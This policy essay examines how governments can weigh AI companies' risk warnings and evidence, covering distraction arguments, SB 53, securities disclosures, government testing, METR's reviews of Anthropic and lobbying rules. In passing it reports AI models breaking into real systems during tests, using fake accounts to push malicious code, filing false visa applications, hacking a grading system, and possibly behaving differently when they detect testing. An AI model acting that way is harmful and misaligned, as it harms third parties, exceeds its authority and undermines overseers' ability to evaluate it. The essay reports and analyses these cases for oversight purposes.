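Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI executives' warnings of future catastrophe are a new trick that replaces one used by tobacco companies. In December 1953, American tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. In early 2023, European legislators were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. Kayser-Bril argues that talk of extinction made those problems look small and made the companies look like the only ones who could control their creations.

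*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) relies mainly on evidence about timing. Official lists of AI risks from Washington in 2016 and Brussels in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. But ChatGPT had appeared between 2021 and 2023, and officials might have begun to worry about extreme risks because of it. Kayser-Bril also complains that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 then paused. This is a fair criticism of Musk, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had not signed the letter calling for the pause.

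Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint in September 2026. She told the Associated Press, in the story carried by Hürriyet Daily News, that talk of unproven threats put Silicon Valley in a more comfortable position than talk of data centres, surveillance, hacking incidents or war. She said of military AI, "you can see that these systems are already used to kill people". Her point about war is strong, because rules on the four risks in Amodei's June plan would do nothing about the use of AI in war. Her point about hacking is weaker, because Amodei's September warning was largely about a hacking incident.

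*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. Talk of extinction must increase hype and investment in AI, or have some similar effect, and that effect must draw attention away from current harms. The paper finds these steps largely unsupported. For example, ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. The paper accepts that executives could distract from current harms if they resist regulation while promoting self-regulation, but the distraction would then come from how they use the warnings, not from the warnings themselves.

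Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the psychological part of the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

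The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, compared with the control group. The p-values in brackets are adjusted because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if none were true. Adjusted values below 0.05 are unlikely to be chance.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
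| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people more worried about extinction but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. One result, a drop of 0.42 in how much people thought immediate harms would matter, suggests some distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

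But a person answering a survey can rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas a Senate committee that spends a day on biological weapons cannot spend that day on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's findings, which do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also read a handful of headlines once, while officials have heard the warnings for years.

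Evidence about institutions is thinner. *AI Safety* (2024) compares the EU AI Act's first draft of April 2021 with the wording under debate in December 2023. In the first draft, "safety" nearly always meant people's health and safety. The paper argues that by December 2023 the safety of AI models had pushed this meaning into the background. The change in wording is modest evidence, because the final Act kept its duties for high-risk uses alongside new ones for the most capable models. In Britain, a House of Lords committee seems to have resisted distraction without dismissing the danger. It called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe, according to the summary in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

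Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that the techniques companies present as answers to worries about privacy, fairness and safety also give them legal influence. Their examples include encryption, synthetic data and federated learning, which trains a model without collecting everyone's data in one place. A company that trains on synthetic data may argue, for instance, that a law on personal data does not apply to it. A company with its own tests and safety methods can argue that officials should adopt those instead of writing stricter ones. The techniques may still work well. An official can believe a company's claim that its safeguard blocks most dangerous requests and still refuse to accept the safeguard as a substitute for a legal duty.

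### Who decides how much risk the public bears?

Even if Amodei is right about every fact and forecast, it doesn't follow that he should decide what happens next. Nobody elected him, the public would bear most of the danger, and the choice of how much danger to accept in return for new medicines or faster growth depends on values. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, made this case to Curi after accusing Altman of asking the world to accept some bad things for the sake of AI's benefits. "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe," he said.

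Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, would leave more to the companies. The day after Amodei's September essay, he said on CNN that Congress should resist an "emergency moratorium" and that the companies could stop work at any time. "For them to cry out for us to stop it, this is a partnership," he said, and he called Congress "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology. Sacks had also said the companies should simply pace themselves (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two weeks after the interview, hours before the White House lunch, Johnson said he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary (Stan, 2026, *'I hope it's voluntary'*).

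Johnson is right that Congress knows less than Anthropic about how models work. That is a reason to ask the company for facts and take its forecasts seriously, but it does not settle who should choose the acceptable level of risk. Congress also knows less than Boeing about aircraft, so it funds an agency that employs aircraft experts. Johnson also urged caution because the companies had "no consensus" on what the guardrails should be. But if Congress waits for them to agree, the company that least wants a rule can block it by refusing to agree.

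His third reason was the speed of AI development. In *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), his office's text of his remarks after the lunch, he said that a House task force and a Senate group had both published AI principles in 2024, but that much of that work was now obsolete because the companies had moved so far ahead. This counts against writing technical details into a statute, but much less against letting an agency set and update them.

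The partnership he praised that day was a set of voluntary commitments. In *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, Gold and Talcott (2026) immediately asked how anyone would enforce it. Trump called it morally binding. According to 李, Warren and Blumenthal, again citing press reports, wrote that Zuckerberg had played a central part in shaping the accord and that Huang had helped win over other companies. They also asked whether the administration had consulted independent evaluators, consumer groups, academics or the operators of critical infrastructure about its earlier testing framework. A partnership between the government and the companies excludes most of the people at risk.

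Even Congress represents only some of the people an AI disaster would harm. People in Kenya or India would also suffer, and they don't vote in congressional elections. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticizes rich countries for treating extinction as the most important risk when AI already harms people elsewhere.

Khanna's argument is also limited because it does not establish what Congress should do. If legislators reject every proposal from a billionaire and pass nothing, billionaires will keep making the decisions. His argument therefore supports a law that gives those decisions to public officials, and it would be odd to reject such a law because Amodei had asked for it.

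### Should executives say less?

By October 2026, some politicians wanted executives to stop talking. Lawmakers and White House advisers told Curi that AI leaders switched between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance, and that this was making a difficult debate impossible. Senator John Curtis of Utah said they were "tripping over their own shoelaces" trying to explain what AI was good for. Someone familiar with congressional offices complained that the companies' weekend essays only made everyone wake up on Monday thinking "these guys are awful". Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, saw an opportunity and wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political money and data centres.

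*'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter of objection that Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei on 5 October. Moreno could not see how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings in a product that it said might lead to their extinction. He quoted Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", and Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. Moreno called this "panic-inducing commentary" and complained that it left out how AI could defend Americans against the threats.

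His last complaint is reasonable. A warning that gives people nothing to do may frighten them without making anyone safer, and an executive who knows how defenders could use a model should tell them. The argument that warning of danger contradicts selling shares is less convincing. Someone can think a company has a 75% chance of doing enormous good and still worry about the other 25%. Prospective investors are also among those who most need to hear about the danger, and a company that warned the Senate while reassuring its investors would deserve much harsher criticism.

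Silence from executives would also leave officials less informed. The same officials who wanted less talk from Anthropic were furious that it had not told them sooner about its model's false visa applications. "They were hiding the ball," one said. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. The officials wanted fewer public forecasts and earlier private disclosure of facts, and a company could provide both. But if executives get angry letters when they share bad news, they may withhold facts as well as forecasts.

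Even if a chief executive stays quiet, others from the company may still speak publicly. Coxon had already resigned, and Hubinger was speaking for himself. If Amodei had said nothing, Congress would still have heard that Anthropic's researchers feared for humanity, but would not have known whether their chief executive agreed.

### The case for regulation without the executives

To help show how much the case for regulation depends on AI chief executives' word, the table lists five claims they have used to argue for it and the evidence that remains for each without any chief executive's statement.

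| Claim | Support from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| AI can find serious weaknesses in software | Strong: the National Security Agency has used a model for this |
| AI agents attack targets nobody chose | Strong: Hugging Face and the Australian government were on the receiving end |
| AI could help someone make a biological weapon | Moderate: outside experts agree, but companies ran many of the tests |
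| AI is rapidly speeding up AI research | Weak: most of the figures come from the companies |
| A swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year | Very weak: the timing is Amodei's own forecast |

The broadest independent assessment is the International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. Its second edition came out in February 2026, before Claude Mythos and the Hugging Face attack. It describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the weaknesses in real software, and warns that tests before release have become less reliable because some models can tell a test from ordinary use. It makes no policy recommendations, so it neither supports nor opposes any executive's plan. It also relies partly on information from the companies. For example, one reason it gives for concern about biological weapons is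 that several developers added safeguards in 2025 after their own tests failed to rule out that a model could help a novice develop such weapons.

Independent experts would also set different priorities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them which three of 24 risks worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8% of the experts, which fits the executives' warnings. Another 23.5% chose the concentration of power, and 22.1% chose disinformation. The plans of mid-2026 contain much about weapons and cyberattacks but little about concentrated power, and a law that strengthened the largest developers could concentrate power further.

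Officials would have a good case for testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and requiring companies to report incidents even if Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had said nothing about AI risk or regulation. The case for limiting the speed of AI research depends much more on what executives say, because the companies hold the best evidence about how fast AI is improving itself.

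Anyone who sets aside executives' statements when judging the case for regulation has to do the same when judging the case against it. Without Zuckerberg's assurance that each company has enough reason to be careful, or Huang's that customers will punish careless companies, the case against regulation would rest on the cost of rules, officials' limited expertise and competition with China. Those considerations are serious, and they would be equally strong if neither man had mentioned them.

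### Waiting for evidence that the companies hold

An official who distrusts both warnings and reassurances may decide to wait for better evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that waiting can favour the companies, because they hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to share it. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to threaten some users in February 2023, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers also commonly advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, since a court may later read the document. A government that waits for evidence of harm before requiring disclosure may never get that evidence if it will not appear without disclosure.

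When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress had written to urge him to reject the bill, partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties. Casper and colleagues compare their letter to 1965 testimony in which a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The resemblance proves little on its own, since people also ask for evidence when a danger is imaginary, and the researchers warn against treating everyone who asks for it as an ally of industry. However, they found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had undisclosed ties to companies.

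A clean record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. A spacecraft with a 10% chance of disaster on each flight would still have a 39% chance of completing nine flights safely, so nine successes are weak evidence that the tenth flight will be safe.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by blocking a release. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, let outsiders check those assessments and report incidents. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to delay substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation, which produces that evidence. Of the fifteen process measures they list,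 the European Union had fully adopted nine by February 2025, while the United States and Britain had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI risks. State laws in California, New York and Illinois have since required the largest American developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

They are probably too relaxed about compliance costs. They call the risk that some companies will do unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" next to the dangers of AI. That is true of a registration form but less obviously true of fifteen duties at once. They also argue that the burden would be light because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do much of the work, but companies have since weakened several of their promises. A duty to report also covers only what a company has noticed, so it would have revealed the false visa applications by Anthropic's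 model at most a couple of weeks sooner.

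## How can officials use what companies know without being steered by them?

Officials need some facts that only the companies have, so they cannot stop listening to them. But governments can punish false statements, check claims, fund other sources of advice, and limit how closely companies work with the people who write the rules. Most of these methods are already in use somewhere, though companies can get round all of them to some extent.

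### Penalties for false statements

Lying to Congress under oath is a federal crime in the United States. So is knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency or a congressional investigation, even without an oath. Either is punishable by up to five years in prison, but prosecutors rarely bring such cases. The lawyer P.J. Meitl found in 2007 that courts had convicted only six people of perjury or related offences before Congress since the 1940s.

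In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies swore to a House subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The Justice Department investigated them for perjury but charged nobody. A prosecutor would have had to prove what each man believed. AI executives' most important statements are also about what they believe, so an oath adds little to them. An oath adds more when the question is narrow and about the past. "Has any of your models entered a computer system without permission since January?" is much harder to dodge than "Is your technology safe?"

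California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further than an oath because it also covers public statements. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

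In principle this covers exaggeration as well as reassurance. But it applies only to what a developer says about its own models, so a forecast about a future swarm of agents probably falls outside it, as does Huang's general view that the market punishes unsafe products. The penalty is also small, since the state's attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Bad publicity may worry a company more than a fine. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed the accusation.

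SB 53 also makes developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The false visa applications that Anthropic's model filed and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal injured nobody, so California probably did not require a report of either. A legislature that wants early warning would have to require reports of near misses too, as aviation regulators do.

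Large developers must also send the emergency office regular summaries of how they assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. These summaries may be more useful than the incident reports because they cover models that the public has not seen. The law exempts the summaries from disclosure, so the public will not see them.

### What Anthropic told investors

The heaviest penalties for false statements come from securities law. If a prospectus contains an important falsehood or a misleading omission, investors who lose money can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The chief executive has to sign the filing and is personally liable unless he can show he took reasonable care. Investors can also sue over an essay, but they would have to prove that the writer lied or was reckless.

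A warning in a prospectus is not necessarily more credible than one in an essay, because a company takes little legal risk by including it. Investors sue over risks that a company hid, but nobody sues over a listed risk that never arrives, so lawyers list everything they can think of. Anthropic's section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Reassurances and precise facts in a prospectus carry more legal risk for the company than warnings do.

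The table compares the prospectus with Amodei's public warnings. The prospectus quotations come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, and Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

| Subject | Amodei in public | Anthropic's prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | A 10–25% chance | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
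| Agents acting alone | Within 6–12 months a swarm could take over the internet | Systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
| AI that improves AI | Companies must slow down, and the law should set a speed limit | Progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" |
| Understanding the models | Researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside | Anthropic's ability to measure whether models behave as intended "may decline" |

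Amodei warns the public about much the same dangers that his company discloses to investors, but the quoted passages from the prospectus leave out his odds and dates. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger "quite a lot", mentioning extinction only briefly and treating control of AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

The larger difference concerns self-improving AI. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A month after the company filed, Amodei asked for a law to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely hold both positions. But officials who want to know what Anthropic will do if Congress passes no such law should probably go by the prospectus and expect the company to keep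 pursuing self-improving AI.

The prospectus is also useful for facts. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more passwords, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Companies have a strong reason to get such details right. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle a complaint by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales. For two years the company had described misuse of its users' data as something that might happen, when it knew that Cambridge Analytica had already misused the data. Officials can ask whether each risk a company lists has already happened.

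Securities law leaves two large gaps for officials who want to rely on company disclosures. First, it protects people who buy shares but not members of the public who might die in an epidemic. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that AI companies should publish a second prospectus for everyone else. Second, the government doesn't vouch for what a prospectus says. The cover of Anthropic's carries the standard notice that the SEC has not passed judgement on its accuracy, and lawsuits come only after someone has lost money.

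### Government testers

A government can also test the models itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has over a hundred technical staff and tests models from most of the leading developers. CAISI, its US counterpart, is smaller. Both rely largely on companies agreeing to share their models. The European Commission can demand access to a model under the AI Act, a power it gained only in August 2026.

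Government testers have already found security flaws that companies missed. In 2025 CAISI discovered two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. An attacker who combined them with other tricks could take over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that outsiders help with security flaws, which a company wants to find anyway, but weaker evidence about tests that might delay a release.

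AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5 produced a much less welcome result. The testers asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards switched off and internet access left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model did things outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI published its findings in August, and Anthropic published its analysis in October.

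XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models could tell they were being tested. The second explanation would mean that good test results reveal little about how a model behaves elsewhere. If only Anthropic had run the tests, officials would not have known that the explanation was disputed. The case also counts against AISI, whose test set-up let the model reach the people it harassed. AISI has since stopped leaving internet access on by default.

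Companies can weaken such tests without breaking any agreement by handing a model over only days before its release, or by sharing only the finished version. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the attack is not in dispute.

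Deadlines can also do damage. American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 to help the Food and Drug Administration review drugs faster, and in return the agency aims to finish its reviews by target dates. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before those dates were more likely to have safety problems later. Hassabis's plan would give testers up to 30 days with each model, and officials should want the power to pause that deadline.

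### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the research group that ran the programming trial, has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims more closely than any other outsider. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. It claims that the models probably lack strong abilities to act in secret, that known misalignment would do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably catch much of what remained.

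In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low. They based this mostly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. They also doubted that the methods behind this conclusion would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

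The summary "METR agrees that the risk is low" is therefore accurate but misleading. If a review would probably have reached the same verdict on a more dangerous model, the verdict should hardly change an official's estimate of the risk. METR's reason will also soon be out of date, because the models' abilities grow every few months. The reviewers learned something more valuable from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Amodei admits in his September essay that, however long Anthropic's reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as a concession that a long report may be incomplete.

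On 5 November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the risk that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research in the same risk report. The terms of METR's work have improved, though Anthropic still sets them.

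| | October review | November review | Team embedded since October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | Anthropic's internal risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Internal tools, from inside Anthropic's offices |
| What Anthropic could block | The whole review, or any part of it | Non-public information | Some sensitive details |

Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, and METR says feedback from the company led only to minor changes. For the November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Six METR staff now work at Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto, though *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes,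 2026) notes that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties would have to step aside from an audit. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to ignore its findings. METR wrote "far from adequate" while Anthropic could still have vetoed the review, and one would not expect that phrase from a captive reviewer.

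Even preparing for an outside review can uncover incidents a company has missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three break-ins by its models. In August, staff gathering records to share with METR noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then scanned 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Within weeks it discovered the false visa applications, so either the scan had not covered them or nobody had thought them serious enough.

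Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, looks less independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consulting firm but also says that evaluators should not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially. Accenture has a business partnership with Anthropic to sell Claude to large companies, and the two firms each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there is no settled system for funding such work and no standard for what evaluators should see. A government could solve both problems by charging developers a fee, choosing the evaluators itself and writing their right of access into law.

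### Employees, advocates and other witnesses

Employees often know about a problem before any tester does. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and only when they report to managers or the authorities. Coxon, who worked on pre-training and posted his warning on X, would probably have met neither condition. California's general whistleblower law protects more people, but mainly when they report something illegal, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

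Paying whistleblowers may matter more than protecting them. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. In health care the government is often the victim, and a whistleblower who helps it recover money can keep a share. An AI researcher with millions of dollars in company stock has a financial reason to keep quiet. The SEC pays whistleblowers, but only when it collects a large penalty for breaking securities law. Companies can also bind their staff with confidentiality agreements, although SEC rules forbid agreements that stop people from talking to the agency. In July 2024 whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using agreements that broke those rules.

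Public-interest groups seldom have inside information, but they can examine a company's argument if someone pays them to. Most American states have an office that represents households when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. California also makes utilities pay the costs of outside groups whose evidence contributed substantially to a decision. In Carpenter and Moss's 2013 edited book, Daniel Schwarcz examined similar schemes in insurance, including a Texas agency that argues for policyholders. He concluded that they can counter capture, though his case studies cannot show by how much. No government has set up such an office for AI. A company could weaken such an office by keeping its own evidence confidential, or by funding friendlier groups to speak for the public as well.

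Legislators can choose their witnesses at no extra cost. On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack, so the senators did not have to rely on OpenAI's account of its own failure or on its competitors' accounts. The model of two opposed advisers suggests that the senators would have learned even more if someone from OpenAI had testified alongside him, with a right of reply.

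All this helps only if someone in government can follow the argument. Nolan McCarty's chapter in the Carpenter and Moss book models regulation in fields so complex that only the industry understands them, and finds that regulators' decisions tend to end up close to what the industry wants. Congress once had its own technical staff, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995. Rebuilding that capacity means competing for staff with AI companies, which can hire the best people away.

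It also matters which department the staff work in. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, one US agency both collected money from offshore drilling and policed its safety. Christopher Carrigan argues in the same book that politicians had wanted the agency to put revenue first, though many people blamed its failures on capture. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business, so it could face similar pressure even if no company tried to influence it.

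### Meetings, jobs and money

Since 2014 European commissioners and their closest staff have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Ireland goes further by requiring lobbyists to report three times a year whom they contacted, on what subject and what result they wanted. A similar rule in Washington would have let outsiders compare Amodei's essays with his staff's requests months before Anthropic's draft bill leaked. There is little evidence that registers change decisions, and they mainly help by making contradictions easier to find. Companies can avoid them by working through trade associations or meeting at social events, and a register would list the White House lunch without revealing what anyone said there.

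Waiting periods are meant to stop former officials from selling their contacts, which are valuable. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Senior American officials must wait one year, or two for the most senior, before lobbying their old agency, but they can take a new job at once and advise their colleagues there on whom to call.

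A longer ban on taking jobs at all would close that gap, but it could keep good engineers out of CAISI. The prospect of a job in industry does not always make officials lenient. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who later joined firms defending companies had, if anything, been tougher than others, perhaps to show their skill. A ban on contacting former colleagues, with a wide definition of contact, probably does more good than harm.

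Telling people who pays for advice can backfire. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. Each had an adviser who had seen the jar up close and earned more if the estimate was too high. When the advisers had to reveal this incentive, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The listeners discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their estimates were worse than those of listeners who were not told. Officials should still want think tanks and witnesses to name their funders, but they need to act on the information, such as by asking someone with a different funder.

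### Amodei's September essay, claim by claim

An official who received Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 could ask four questions about each of its main claims. Who gains if people believe it? What would we see if it were false? Who else could confirm it? And what has Amodei given up by making it?

Officials can readily accept Amodei's claim that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and tried to hack the system grading them. Anthropic gains from a competitor's embarrassment, and Amodei gave up nothing by telling the story, but OpenAI and Hugging Face would have said at once if it were false. OpenAI had itself disclosed the attack, and METR published an investigation two weeks before Amodei's essay. His description of the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" is an interpretation, which officials could check against METR's report.

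He also says that similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic. This claim is credible mainly because the company had told the victims, who could contradict it. An admission that harms the speaker's own company is normally more credible too, but this one revealed nothing new, because Anthropic had already disclosed three break-ins in July and the fourth three days before the essay.

Amodei's claim that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, because AI now helps to build AI, needs more care. Anthropic benefits if people believe it, because it supports his request for limits and impresses investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was then leading the AI race and talking of a $30 trillion market. If the claim were false, Anthropic's internal measures of research output would be flat, but outsiders could not see those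 in September. By November METR had seen extensive private data and thought the early-warning threshold might already have been crossed in July, which supports Amodei. But he was describing the whole industry, and nobody had examined OpenAI or Google in the same way. Officials should believe him about Anthropic and ask OpenAI and Google for their numbers.

The essay's most alarming forecast is that a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet in 6–12 months, which means between March and September 2027. This forecast helps anyone who wants limits on AI, including Anthropic. Amodei took a risk by naming a date, because people will quote it if he is wrong. But if no takeover has happened by the end of September 2027, that would not prove him wrong, since he said only that a swarm "could be capable" of it. AISI or the National Security Agency could run a better test much sooner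 by building a sealed copy of a large network and measuring how much of it the best agents can take and hold against defenders. If the agents cannot hold a small network by the spring, the forecast would look doubtful. Until then, his earlier forecasts suggest that he is often right about what models will be able to do but expects it a year or so too soon. That would be reason enough to start strengthening networks now, which is worth doing anyway.

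He also predicts that an extra year or two would "greatly reduce" the risk if researchers used it to study how to control AI. This prediction favours companies that are ahead, because a slowdown helps them stay there. It is also the hardest to test, since if companies do slow down, nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) highlights his admission that researchers understand little about their models, which makes the extra time look necessary but not obviously sufficient. The official could ask which problems Anthropic expects to solve in the first six months, then ask university researchers who don't work for an AI company to assess the list.

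Requests cannot be true or false, so the second question becomes what we would see if they did not work. Amodei wants governments to make every frontier developer accept embedded evaluators. Anthropic would gain from this because it already has them, but it has also taken on a real burden, even if it can still back out. If the scheme were failing, the evaluators would never publish anything unwelcome, but METR already has. The official could support this request with little hesitation, provided the government, not the company, chooses the evaluators.

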